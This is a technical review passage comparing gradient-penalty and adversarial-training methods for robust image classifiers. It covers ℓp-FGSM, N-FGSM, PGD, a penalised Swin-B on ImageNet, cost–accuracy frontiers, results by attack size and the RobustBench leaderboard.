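Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, noticed that single-step training collapses under ℓ∞ attacks but stays stable under ℓ2 attacks. They therefore train with a norm between the two. Their attack, ℓp-FGSM, changes input value i by

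δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ|/‖g‖_q)^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Consider an image with three pixel values, where the slopes of the loss are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1. Ordinary FGSM, the limit of very large p, moves all three values by ε. With p = 11, the moves shrink to 0.96ε, 0.88ε and 0.82ε, and with p = 2, to 0.91ε, 0.37ε and 0.18ε. A lower p thus puts less of the attack on pixels that hardly affect the loss.

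No fixed p worked everywhere. Low values gave weak robustness, and high values led to collapse at a threshold that varied by dataset. Mehouachi and Jabari instead choose p separately for each image, based on how concentrated its gradient g is. One of their measures is (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)², roughly the number of input values that matter. For the three slopes above, it is 2.1 out of a possible 3. They lower p when a few pixels dominate the gradient, as happened around the time of a collapse.

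On a WideResNet-28-10 at ε = 8/255, single-step adversarial training with ℓp-FGSM reached 42.43% accuracy under AutoAttack and 79.81% on clean images. CURE, the curvature penalty, reached 38.50% and 83.11% on the same architecture, so ℓp-FGSM was 3.9 points more accurate under attack and 3.3 points less accurate on clean images. ℓp-FGSM probably also used less compute. Its 30 epochs, at 4 passes per image each, come to 120 passes per image, while CURE's 20 epochs of fine-tuning take 140 to 180, on top of the ordinary training that precedes it.

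The 3.9-point difference doesn't measure the methods alone, because the training recipes also differ too much. CURE fine-tuned a normally trained network on a short schedule from 2018, while ℓp-FGSM used a longer adversarial schedule. Recipe effects of this size are common. For example, N-FGSM scored 41.65% in Mehouachi and Jabari's AutoAttack tests and 45.26% in Teymourian and colleagues' tests on the same architecture. The comparison between PGD-2 and CURE is clearer, since PGD-2 was ahead by 4.2 points on both clean and robust accuracy.

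### How do pure penalties compare?

GradAlign and ELLE are added to single-step training, and none of the networks compared above was trained with a gradient penalty alone. Older results give a partial answer for that case.

Finlay and Oberman compared their finite-difference penalty with a low-compute baseline, Free training with m = 8. Their best penalised network was 2.8 points more robust at 8/255 and 11 points more accurate on clean images. This is evidence for the penalty, but the penalised network took 2.5 times as long to train, and Free training is one of the weaker low-compute methods. In Pan and Yao's runs, N-FGSM beat Free training by 3.4 points in about the same time.

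On the more recent CIFAR-10 evidence, the penalty and N-FGSM give up about the same amount of robustness relative to PGD training, and N-FGSM takes one pass fewer per update. The penalty trailed the PGD baseline in its own study by 2.5 points, and N-FGSM trailed the baseline in its study by 2.7. Under AutoAttack, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' penalised ResNet-18 variant scored 39.60% after 300 epochs, or about 1,500 passes per image, while Pan and Yao's N-FGSM network scored 47.77% after 400 passes, with slightly higher clean accuracy. Differences in training recipe probably account for much of the gap between those two scores.

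### Is the gradient penalty good value on Swin-B?

The ImageNet result is the strongest case for a pure penalty. The last column shows robust accuracy divided by compute, which is calculated from the published timings and expressed in multiples of ordinary training.

| Training method | Compute | AutoAttack, ε = 4/255 (%) | Points per unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
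| Gradient penalty | 2.47 | 51.58 | 20.9 |
| PGD-3 | 3.93 | 56.12 | 14.3 |

By this ratio, the penalty is 46% more efficient. PGD-3 gains another 4.54 points but uses 1.46 more units of compute, which is only 3.1 points per extra unit. At the measured speeds, the extra compute is about 25 V100 GPU-days over 100 epochs, or between 5 and 6 GPU-days per point.

The ratio is a poor guide to which method to use, because very low compute can make it almost arbitrarily high. A classifier that always answers "deer" is right on 10% of CIFAR-10 images under any attack and needs no training, so its ratio is infinite. In Pan and Yao's runs, plain FGSM gained 18.7 points per 1,000 seconds and PGD training gained 7.2, but anyone who wanted a robust network would still choose PGD training, which scored 13 points higher. Further gains in robustness take more compute per point, so stopping early nearly always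 gives a higher ratio.

A cost-accuracy frontier avoids this. It keeps every method that no other method beats on both cost and robust accuracy, and discards the rest. A user can then pick the most robust method within a given budget. On CIFAR-10, Pan and Yao's frontier has five methods:

| Training method | Training time (s) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS-CS | 1,824 | 48.64 |
| FGSM-UAP | 2,552 | 49.44 |
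| LIET | 2,605 | 49.99 |
| NuAT | 2,937 | 50.10 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 7,027 | 50.49 |

FGSM-RS-CS is a variant of FGSM-RS designed to make training converge more smoothly, and FGSM-UAP starts its attack from a perturbation that works on many images at once. GradAlign and ELLE are not on this frontier or the ones for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. PGD training is also missing from the Tiny-ImageNet frontier, because LIET scored 0.11 points higher and took 40% as long. A lead that small could be chance, so the spread between runs matters when reading a frontier.

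On Swin-B, both the penalty and PGD-3 are on the frontier, but that means little because so few methods were tested. Single-step training would take about 1.96 units of compute, half as much as PGD-3. It would push the penalty off the frontier if it reached 51.58%, which is 4.5 points below PGD-3. N-FGSM trailed much longer PGD attacks by 1.0 to 2.7 points across Pan and Yao's three datasets and by about 2 points in Teymourian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. With a similar loss on Swin-B, single-step training would reach 53% to 55%, beating the penalty with 20% less compute. This projection shouldn't be treated as a result, because N-FGSM trailed PGD-10 by 49 points on PathMNIST.

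### Adding the cost of tuning

A fair comparison counts the compute used in every training run, not only the last one. On Swin-B, one PGD-3 run uses as much compute as 1.59 full-length runs with the penalty, which leaves 59 epochs for tuning the penalty's weight and learning rate. Compared with single-step adversarial training, the penalty has no compute left for tuning because one full-length run already uses more.

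Single-step methods need tuning too, and they can need a lot of it on unfamiliar data. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings on PathMNIST and measured robust accuracy under PGD-10:

- N-FGSM rose from 18.84% to 37.08% when they halved its step, but the same change lowered its CIFAR-10 score from 48.73% to 39.84%.
- GradAlign never got above 8.65% with any of five weights.
- ELLE improved from 40.52% to 44.21% with a weight 16 times larger, which cost it 4.4 points on CIFAR-10.

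PGD-2 scored 47.50% with its standard settings. At Pan and Yao's timings, five GradAlign runs take as long as four PGD runs, so even a modest search over GradAlign's settings takes longer than the single PGD run it was meant to replace. Teymourian and colleagues tuned SORA on CIFAR and, to a limited extent, on PathMNIST, then kept its settings fixed. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA scored 18.56% in a single run, compared with 15.52% for N-FGSM.

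### The missing experiment

The most informative test would be to train the same Swin-B with single-step adversarial training, using the same starting point and recipe as the gradient penalty. The main comparison by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues covers only ordinary training, the penalty and PGD-3, and there seems to be no published result for the single-step case.

There are reasons to expect single-step training to work there. Teymourian and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, and plain FGSM did not collapse, scoring 21.91% under AutoAttack compared with 22.21% for PGD-2. However, these networks were weak, and on PathMNIST the same architecture scored only 8.02% with FGSM, compared with 43.09% for PGD-2.

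On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, plain FGSM also seems fairly safe from collapse. In the ResNet-50 results that Mehouachi and Jabari list, it kept 25.86% robust accuracy under PGD-50 at 4/255 and fell to 0.08% only at 6/255. Their own method reached 28.35% at 4/255 and 19.79% at 6/255.

Smooth activation functions may help further. Xie and colleagues' single-step ResNet-50 with SiLU scored nearly 12 points higher than the SiLU ResNet-50 trained with the gradient penalty. But it scored 9 points higher than the PGD-3 model in the gradient-penalty study too, so most of its lead over the penalty model must come from the training recipe and from Xie and colleagues' weaker test attack, PGD-200.

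A useful experiment would match compute as well as epochs. In the time it takes to train for 100 epochs with the penalty, the same hardware could run about 63 epochs of PGD-3, 84 of PGD-2 or 126 of single-step training. A single-step run of 100 epochs would take a little over four days on the eight GPUs that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used.

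## How do clean accuracy and attack size change the comparison?

Every method compared so far has at least one setting that trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy: the penalty's weight for a sensitivity penalty, β for TRADES, and the training ε for PGD training. One training run gives one point on this trade-off curve, so a method can look more robust only because its setting favored robustness more. High clean accuracy can mislead in the same way. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-100 runs, the fast method SSAT had one of the highest clean accuracies, 66.79%, but its 18.83% accuracy under AutoAttack was 6 points below N-FGSM's.

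It is fairer to compare the methods at the same clean accuracy or across their full curves of clean versus robust accuracy. This takes a lot of compute because each point on a TRADES curve requires training a new model, according to *MixedNUTS* (2024).

### How much can the setting change a ranking?

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) compares TRADES with PGD training on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack plus a further strong attack at 8/255. With both methods trained at 8/255, TRADES was 1.1 points more robust (51.91% against 50.80%) and 2.1 points less accurate on clean images (82.74% against 84.85%). Raising the training ε of PGD to 9.6/255 gave 51.81% robust and 83.60% clean accuracy, so almost all of TRADES's lead in robustness had come from its position on the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

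As models become more robust, further gains in robust accuracy require larger losses of clean accuracy. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) includes a test of ReBAT, a recent form of adversarial training, with the attack enlarged to 10/255 partway through training. Clean accuracy fell from 82.09% to 77.57%, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 50.72% to 50.91%.

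TRADES curves also differ between implementations. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with a low TRADES weight and got 91.49% clean accuracy but only 3.31% under PGD-20. The low-β network of Zhang and colleagues scored 26.53% at almost the same clean accuracy. Hou and Liu also trained a network with PGD at ε = 2/255, which got 91.11% clean accuracy and scored 28.68%. Comparing a penalty with TRADES at about 91% clean accuracy could therefore lead to opposite conclusions, depending on whose TRADES results are used.

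Some papers on adversarial training compare curves. *MemLoss* (2025), for example, varies β from 4 down to 1.5 and compares a new method with TRADES at similar clean accuracy. No such curves seem to exist for a gradient penalty and PGD training. The closest are Finlay and Oberman's results, which cover two penalty weights and two training sizes.

### The penalty's curve on Swin-B

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured part of the tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy on ImageNet by varying the penalty's weight. They fine-tuned their trained Swin-B for 30 epochs at each setting, with a weight of λ on the penalty and 2 − λ on the ordinary loss. Raising λ from 1.2 to 1.4 increased accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from 51.58% to 52.48% and reduced clean accuracy from 77.78% to 76.2%. The extra epochs may account for some of the gain in robustness.

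This change raises the ratio of the two weights from 1.5 to 2.33, as if the penalty were set for an attack of 9.3/255 instead of 6/255. Robust accuracy peaked at λ = 1.4, still 3.64 points below PGD-3. At that setting, the penalised network was also about 1 point less accurate than the PGD-3 network on clean images.

Linear interpolation between the two settings gives the penalty about 51.9% robust accuracy at PGD-3's clean accuracy of 77.20%. The gap between the methods is then about 4.2 points instead of 4.54, so clean accuracy explains very little of the difference on Swin-B.

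Two variants by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues are easier to judge against this curve. Fine-tuning with the penalty on images with added Gaussian noise raised robust accuracy from 51.66% to 52.04% without lowering clean accuracy. This would be a small improvement in the trade-off, but it could be due to chance because it comes from a single run. They also fine-tuned the PGD-3 network for one epoch with the penalty applied to attacked images, which raised robust accuracy from 56.12% to 56.49% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.20% to 76.62%. Raising λ trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy at about the same rate, so this result is weak evidence that combining the two methods is better than using either alone.

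Matching clean accuracy matters much more on CIFAR-10. The PGD-3 network's robust accuracy was 2.45 points higher than the penalty network's, but its clean accuracy was 8 points lower. Tuning the PGD network to regain those 8 points could easily have lowered its robust accuracy by more than 2.45 points, so the penalty might beat this weak baseline at equal clean accuracy.

### Results by attack size

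The size of the test attack changes the Swin-B comparison more than clean accuracy does. The scores below are accuracies under AutoAttack, except those at ε = 0, which are clean accuracies.

| Test ε | Gradient penalty (%) | PGD-3 training (%) | PGD-3's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.78 | 77.20 | −0.58 |
| 1/255 | 72.04 | 72.46 | 0.42 |
| 2/255 | 66.20 | 67.38 | 1.18 |
| 4/255 | 51.58 | 56.12 | 4.54 |

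At an attack size of 1/255, the two methods were practically equal. Under PGD-100, PGD-3's lead kept growing beyond 4/255 but stayed below 10 points at every size up to 32/255. In Finlay and Oberman's results on CIFAR-10, the gap also widened, from 1.7 points at 2/255 to 12.7 at 8/255.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues caution that PGD-3 might have led by more at 1/255 and 2/255 if they had trained it for those sizes. Hou and Liu's CIFAR-10 results give an idea of how much more. They trained a separate ResNet-18 with PGD for each attack size and tested every network at every size with AutoAttack:

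| Training ε | Clean (%) | 1/255 (%) | 2/255 (%) | 4/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 93.09 | 83.65 | 71.31 | 41.12 | 7.12 |
| 2/255 | 91.11 | 82.85 | 75.03 | 51.65 | 17.95 |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 80.64 | 74.22 | 56.07 | 26.78 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 74.32 | 68.10 | 56.97 | 31.29 |

The network trained at 4/255 was 3.0 points worse at 1/255 and 0.8 points worse at 2/255 than the networks trained for those sizes. With a WideResNet-28-10, the network trained at 4/255 was only 0.7 points worse at 1/255 and was 1.6 points better at 2/255. These scores should be read with some care, because the ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 fell from 43.10% under PGD-20 to 31.29% under AutoAttack, a much larger drop than is usual for PGD training.

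If Swin-B behaved similarly, PGD-3 trained for 1/255 might lead by 1 to 3 points at that size instead of 0.42. But the penalty's weight was also chosen for a larger attack. A lighter penalty would probably have raised the penalty-trained network's clean accuracy too, and perhaps its accuracy at 1/255.

Differences in clean accuracy can hide the effect of attack size. Ma and colleagues tested their first-order method, FOAR, at three sizes under the targeted DLR attack. Its deficit relative to PGD training shrank from 13.2 points at 4/255 to 12.7 at 6/255 and 11.4 at 8/255. FOAR was already 14.8 points behind on clean images, and that deficit carried over to every attack size. SOAR's deficit grew from 7.5 points at 4/255 to 20.7 at 8/255.

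Single-step training is more likely to collapse as ε grows, so attack size also affects whether it is a usable alternative. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report in an appendix that they trained Swin-B at 4/255 using FGSM with a random start. At epoch 43, just before the network collapsed, it was 0.8 points less robust than the penalised network under PGD-10. At epoch 57, after the collapse, it scored 52% under FGSM but 9.78% under PGD-100. This is direct evidence for the penalty over the simplest low-compute baseline, and a projected 53% to 55% for single-step training on Swin-B now looks optimistic. More stable methods such as N-FGSM could still do better, but the appendix has no results for them.

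### Why does the gap widen?

The second-order expansion behind SOAR explains most of the pattern. An ℓ∞ attack at full strength moves every input value up or down by ε, so δ = εs, where every entry of s is +1 or −1. Near the image,

L(x + εs) ≈ L(x) + ε · gᵀs + ½ε² · sᵀHs

Here g is the gradient of the loss at the image, and H is the loss's matrix of second derivatives there. The slope term grows in proportion to the attack size ε and can't exceed ε‖g‖₁, which an ℓ1 gradient penalty reduces. The curvature term grows with ε², so doubling ε doubles the slope term and quadruples the curvature term.

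Suppose two networks have the same loss slope at an image, 0.10 per brightness level. The curvature sᵀHs is 0.04 in network A and 0.01 in network B, and each network makes an error once its loss has risen by 0.7.

| ε (brightness levels) | Slope term, both | Curvature term, A | Curvature term, B | Total rise, A | Total rise, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.12 | 0.105 |
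| 2 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 2.08 | 1.12 |

At attack sizes of 1 and 2 levels, both networks classify the image correctly, and the slope accounts for most of the rise. At 4 levels, only network B classifies it correctly. At 8 levels, both networks fail. A gap in accuracy must eventually close again under very large attacks because both networks fail on more and more images.

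The bound that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived leads to the same conclusion. With a gradient of length 1 and a largest curvature of 4, if the loss has to rise by 1 to cause an error, the guaranteed ℓ2 distance to that error is 0.5, half that of a perfectly linear loss. If the loss has to rise by only 0.02, the guaranteed distance is 0.019, compared with 0.020 for a linear loss. Small attacks mostly defeat images that are already close to an error, and for those images curvature matters little compared with the slope.

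But the slope and curvature at the image can't explain the gap on Swin-B, because both were almost the same in the two networks. Ma and colleagues point out that the expansion becomes exact if H is taken at some point between the image and the attacked image. The relevant curvature is therefore the curvature between those two images, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that it rose faster with distance from the original image in the penalised network. The PGD-3 network had the higher loss very close to the image and the lower loss further away, which fits the change in which network was more accurate between ε = 0 and 1/255.

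When a model is confident, an estimate based on the loss and its derivatives at the clean image can be far too low. For a two-class model, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the score margin in favour of the correct class. At m = 6, the loss, its slope and its curvature are all about 0.0025 in magnitude. If an attack lowers the margin by 8, the second-order estimate of the new loss is 0.10, but the true loss is 2.13. PGD training avoids this error because it computes the loss at the attacked image.

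### A penalty that needs no input gradient

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) offers another test of this pattern because its penalty is local by design. The method penalises a network's sensitivity without differentiating anything with respect to the input.

Their method relies on a way of rewriting ReLU. For a layer's values z, there is a vector v of length 1 such that

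ReLU(z) = z − v(vᵀz)

For z = (3, −4), v is (0, −1), and subtracting v(vᵀz) = (0, −4) from z leaves (3, 0), which is ReLU(z). Each ReLU layer therefore acts on its current input like the identity minus a correction in a single direction. Multiplying out the layers gives the fixed map the network would compute without its ReLUs, plus a correction confined to a few directions. The small MNIST network in the tests has seven such directions in a 784-dimensional input space.

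Training works as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and record ReLU(z) − z at each ReLU layer.
2. Pass each of these differences through the remaining layers with their ReLUs left out, which gives a vector φ of class scores.
3. Add a random multiple of φ, between −1 and 1, to the network's actual scores.
4. Penalise the cross-entropy between the altered prediction and the original one, summed over the layers.

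The seven directions seem to matter for attacks. AutoAttack succeeded on 28.01% of test images against an ordinary network at a relative size of 0.1. Removing the part of each change that lay in the seven directions reduced the success rate to 9.20%, while removing the part in seven random directions left it at about 25.4%.

An epoch of Johnson and Rim's sensitivity-penalty training took 12.7 seconds, compared with 5.4 for ordinary training according to their fitted timings. That is equivalent to PGD training with 2.8 steps and 8.7 times faster than PGD-40, but only 5% faster than the 13.4 seconds predicted for PGD-3. PGD-2 was faster, at 10.6 seconds. Johnson and Rim also chose their final network from 25 random starts, and the time per epoch doesn't include those extra runs.

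They measure attack size as the ℓ2 length of the change divided by that of the image. A size of 0.02 corresponds to fewer than 2 brightness levels per pixel if the change is spread evenly. They trained the PGD networks at 0.075 and tested all four with AutoAttack:

| Relative ℓ2 size | Ordinary (%) | Householder penalty (%) | PGD-3 (%) | PGD-40 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.48 | 99.53 | 99.43 | 99.46 |
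| 0.012 | 99.10 | 99.20 | 99.17 | 99.16 |
| 0.020 | 98.63 | 98.97 | 98.96 | 99.02 |
| 0.050 | 95.47 | 97.50 | 97.93 | 98.10 |
| 0.100 | 71.47 | 88.47 | 92.75 | 93.69 |
| 0.150 | 17.54 | 60.33 | 72.53 | 76.03 |

The penalty matched PGD-40 at attack sizes up to 0.012 and PGD-3 up to 0.020, then fell behind. Johnson and Rim attribute its falling behind to the expansion, which describes the network only near the clean image. However, the ordinary network still scored 98.63% at 0.020, so a defense could add very little, and the defended networks differed by at most 14 test images up to that size. At every size from 0.050 to 0.150, the penalty achieved about four fifths of PGD-3's gain over ordinary training. Much of the widening gap may therefore reflect that larger attacks put more images at risk.

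Against ℓ∞ attacks, PGD training scored higher than the penalty at every size tested. When an attack could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the penalty scored 70.05% and PGD-3 scored 86.47%. Such an attack can change the image by up to 2.8 in ℓ2 distance, twice the limit of the largest ℓ2 attack in the table. The Swin-B result at 1/255 is much better evidence that a penalty can match PGD training under small attacks, because the ordinary Swin-B scored 0% against that attack.

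## Why do these penalties rarely appear near the top of robustness leaderboards?

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 networks in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table (8/255) and 30 in its ImageNet table (4/255) as of July 2026. The newest network in either table dated from 2024. Networks treated with a technique called MeanSparse led both tables.

| Dataset | Network | Training | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
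|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | Ten-step TRADES on real and generated images, then post-processing | 93.63 | 75.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 | Ten-step TRADES on real and generated images | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | Ten-step adversarial training on real and generated images | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | Ten-step TRADES on real and generated images | 93.26 | 70.69 |
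| ImageNet | Swin-L with MeanSparse | PGD training, then post-processing | 78.86 | 62.12 |
| ImageNet | Swin-L | PGD training | 78.92 | 59.56 |

Bunzel names the two leaders. The other rows are high-ranking entries from mid-2024 that Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues used as starting points in *MeanSparse* (2024). The RaWideResNet, a modified WideResNet, then ranked fourth on CIFAR-10, and the WideResNet-70-16 ranked fifth.

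MeanSparse modifies a network after adversarial training. Amini and colleagues freeze the network's weights and measure the mean and standard deviation σ of each channel over the training images. Before every activation function, they insert an operator that replaces any value within α · σ of the mean with the mean itself, so small changes inside that band no longer reach the next layer. With a mean of 0.2, σ = 0.4 and α = 0.25, every value between 0.1 and 0.3 becomes 0.2, while 0.35 passes through unchanged.

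The MeanSparse operator has zero slope inside the band, so it masks gradients, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge. They report that an attack designed around the operator lowered robust accuracy slightly but left it well above that of the original networks. MeanSparse also did not give the expected gains on normally trained networks. The underlying networks' robust accuracies, 73.71% and 59.56%, are therefore the safer guide to what training alone has achieved.

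Bunzel describes every leaderboard entry as adversarially trained. That label may include a few old penalty networks lower in the CIFAR-10 table, but none could be near the top. The highest CIFAR-10 AutoAttack score for a pure penalty seems to be 39.60%, from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' ResNet-18 variant. That is 36 points below the leader and 14 below the average entry (53.44%). Qin and colleagues' local-linearity network, which needs an inner search, scored 52.84%, just under the average.

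The ImageNet table is less one-sided. The penalised Swin-B scores 51.58%, which is 10.5 points below the leader but 4.9 points above the average entry (46.69%). It would have ranked somewhere near twelfth in mid-2024. The twelfth-ranked entry at that time scored 52.24% under APGD on cross-entropy, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, so its full AutoAttack score was probably a little lower.

### Would a cost column change the ranking?

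RobustBench has no column for training compute, so a slightly less robust method ranks lower even if it needs less compute. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) found that none of the popular robustness benchmarks took training compute into account. This partly explains why penalties rank low, but it leaves open whether one could reach the top by using the compute it saves to train a larger network or to train for longer.

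That depends on how fast robust accuracy rises with compute. Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the network size, loss, number of attack steps, activation function, weight averaging and use of generated images. They divided the range of compute into 19 bins, took the most robust network in each bin, and fitted a power law:

AutoAttack accuracy = 50.86 · (compute)^0.01

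The exponent is tiny. Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which adds 1.7 points to a network at 73.71%.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report a similar pattern in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They used over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train the WideResNet-94-16 that MeanSparse later improved. They estimate that matching human accuracy on the attacked images, about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited data. That is a gain of about 17 points from nine tenfold increases in compute, or just under 2 points per increase.

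A more recent result is a little more favourable. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (AAAI 2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with ten-step TRADES. Moving from a base-size network trained for 2,000 epochs to a large one trained for 10,000 raised AutoAttack accuracy from 71.31% to 74.97%. At their published training speeds, the second run took about 16 times as long, so the gain was roughly 3 points per tenfold increase in training time.

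We can use these rates to estimate roughly how much robust accuracy a penalty would gain if the compute it saves went into more training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training update with a ten-step attack takes 9 times the compute of an ordinary update. If a gradient penalty update takes 2.5 times the compute of an ordinary one, the ten-step attack takes 3.6 times as much as the penalty, and the saving would add between 1 and 2 points. On Swin-B, PGD-3 took 1.59 times as long as the penalty. That saving would add about half a point, but the penalty was 4.54 points behind.

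This estimate assumes that penalties benefit from extra compute at the same rate as adversarial training, which nobody seems to have measured. But penalties would have to benefit at many times that rate to close the Swin-B gap. Adding a compute column to the leaderboard would show how much compute the penalty saves, and might place the penalty on a compute-accuracy frontier, but would probably not bring it to the top.

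### Network size and generated images

The leading CIFAR-10 networks were also trained on far more data than the networks in any penalty study. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers train a diffusion model to produce more. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million samples, drawn from the original images and 300 million different generated ones.

Wu and colleagues measured how much this helps by changing only the share of generated images in the training mix. Their base-size transformer scored as follows on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 epochs:

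| Share of generated images | Clean (%) | PGD-40, ε = 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16 | 56.85 |
| 20% | 91.28 | 66.73 |
| 50% | 93.28 | 71.29 |
| 90% | 94.40 | 73.77 |
| 100% | 94.41 | 73.56 |

Generated images added 17 points to both robust and clean accuracy. No change to the training loss on a fixed dataset comes close to that gain. Transformers overfit small datasets easily, so a WideResNet would probably gain less.

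Debenedetti and colleagues reached a compatible result by training a statistical model to predict a network's AutoAttack accuracy from its training settings. The most useful predictors were generated images, the choice of loss and the number of weights. The choice between PGD and TRADES and the use of weight averaging made a large difference without generated images, but they mattered less when generated images were used, while the number of weights mattered more.

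Bartoldson and colleagues describe the combined effect with a scaling law for the loss on attacked test images:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants fitted to their runs. The A term shrinks as the network grows, and the B term shrinks as the dataset grows, but E remains no matter how large both become. Better generated images lower both B and E, so image quality affects both the speed of improvement and the final plateau.

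The law also showed that an earlier record-holder, the WideResNet-70-16 in the standings, was too large for its dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a smaller network on more images, with 79 million weights instead of 267 million. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy, almost a point higher.

Nobody seems to have published a sensitivity-penalty run with comparable resources. Debenedetti and colleagues tested only the PGD and TRADES losses, and Bartoldson and colleagues used TRADES throughout. The penalised ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 had a small network as well as a different loss, so much of its 36-point gap to the leader must come from scale. Penalties would plausibly benefit from generated images, perhaps more than adversarial training does, but this is untested. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspected that their penalised network had overfitted to the clean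 training images, and more images are a standard remedy for overfitting.

Extra data explains much less on ImageNet, where Bunzel found that 29 of the 30 entries used no additional training images. Network size still matters, since the leader is a Swin-L and the best penalised network is the smaller Swin-B. But the penalty trailed PGD-3 even when both used the same network and recipe. Unless greater scale reverses that order, a penalised network trained with a leader's resources would still rank below an adversarially trained network with the same resources.

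Trying this at full scale would also take a lot of compute. One run of a very large WideResNet with ten-step TRADES for 400 epochs took Debenedetti and colleagues more than 16 days on four V100 GPUs. Even known recipes are hard to transfer. When the same researchers rebuilt one from its description and released code, they got 59.92%, compared with the published 63.58%. A group adapting such a recipe to a penalty could easily lose as many points to implementation details as to the penalty itself.

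### How the largest projects save compute

Groups working at the largest scale have needed to reduce compute, which might have given penalties an opening. They found other ways to do it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a vision transformer with about a billion weights on more than a billion images and reached 71.0% under AutoAttack on ImageNet at 4/255. Their method, AdvXL, has two stages:

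1. Train for a long time on images reduced to 112 × 112 pixels, attacking each one with a single gradient step.
2. Fine-tune for a much shorter time on images of 224 × 224 pixels, attacking each one with three steps.

They tested both ways of saving compute on a ViT-B/16 trained on ordinary ImageNet. Shrinking the images in the first stage cut that stage's compute by 75% and lowered robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 54.5% to 52.5%. Using one attack step instead of three in that stage halved its remaining compute and left robust accuracy at 52.5%. The smaller images alone saved more compute than a gradient penalty does relative to PGD-3 and lost less than half as much robust accuracy, although the loss was measured with PGD-20, a weaker test than AutoAttack.

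One of these runs is relevant to the missing single-step experiment on Swin-B. When Wang and colleagues used a single attack step in both stages, ViT-B/16 did not collapse, reaching 50.6% accuracy under PGD-20 and 75.0% on clean images. This makes the collapse of FGSM training on Swin-B seem less likely to be a general problem with transformers at this attack size, though the small first-stage images and different recipe may have helped ViT-B/16 avoid it.

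Later work has continued in the same direction. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, used adversarial training to train a vision-language model, which learns from web images and their captions, from scratch. The model's robust accuracy on ImageNet was about 20 points higher than that of the previous best models of this kind. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, improved robustness significantly by replacing the single step that cuts an image into patches at the start of the network with a small stack of convolutions. Most of this effort has gone into adversarial training, so each improvement in scale or architecture is already tuned for it.

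### The standard attack sizes and the ReLU problem

Testing at 8/255 and 4/255 also puts penalties at a disadvantage. There is direct evidence for this, since the penalised Swin-B matched PGD-3 only under the smallest attacks. In an ImageNet table at 1/255, the penalty would look equal to PGD-3, not better.

Bartoldson and colleagues give an independent reason to think that 8/255 is too large for CIFAR-10. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, including those it already got wrong without the attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then tried to classify the attacked versions. On that basis, they judged 727 invalid because the original object was no longer recognisable or the image now seemed to show something else. Excluding them raised the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

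The study was small and the human judges knew what the project was about, so the exact share of invalid images is uncertain. Still, the benchmark is meant to represent small, unnoticeable changes, and attacks at its current size can change what people see. A smaller attack size would be easier to defend, and penalties would do relatively better under it.

The use of ReLU explains why penalties were absent early on better than it explains why they are absent now. Researchers who saw an exact penalty fail on a ReLU network could reasonably have concluded that the idea did not work. The leading adversarial training recipes also moved to smooth activation functions, and Bartoldson and colleagues use SiLU in all their networks. The penalty still trailed PGD-3 when both used smooth functions, so ReLU severely hurts the penalty's performance but does not account for the whole gap.

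### How complete is the leaderboard?

Researchers choose whether to submit a network to RobustBench, and some of the strongest results are missing. AdvXL reached 71.0% on ImageNet, but two years later Bunzel's table of RobustBench results listed 62.12% as the highest score, so AdvXL cannot have been included. Wu and colleagues' large transformer scored 74.97% on CIFAR-10, which would have ranked near the top, but in July 2026 the newest entry on that leaderboard was from 2024.

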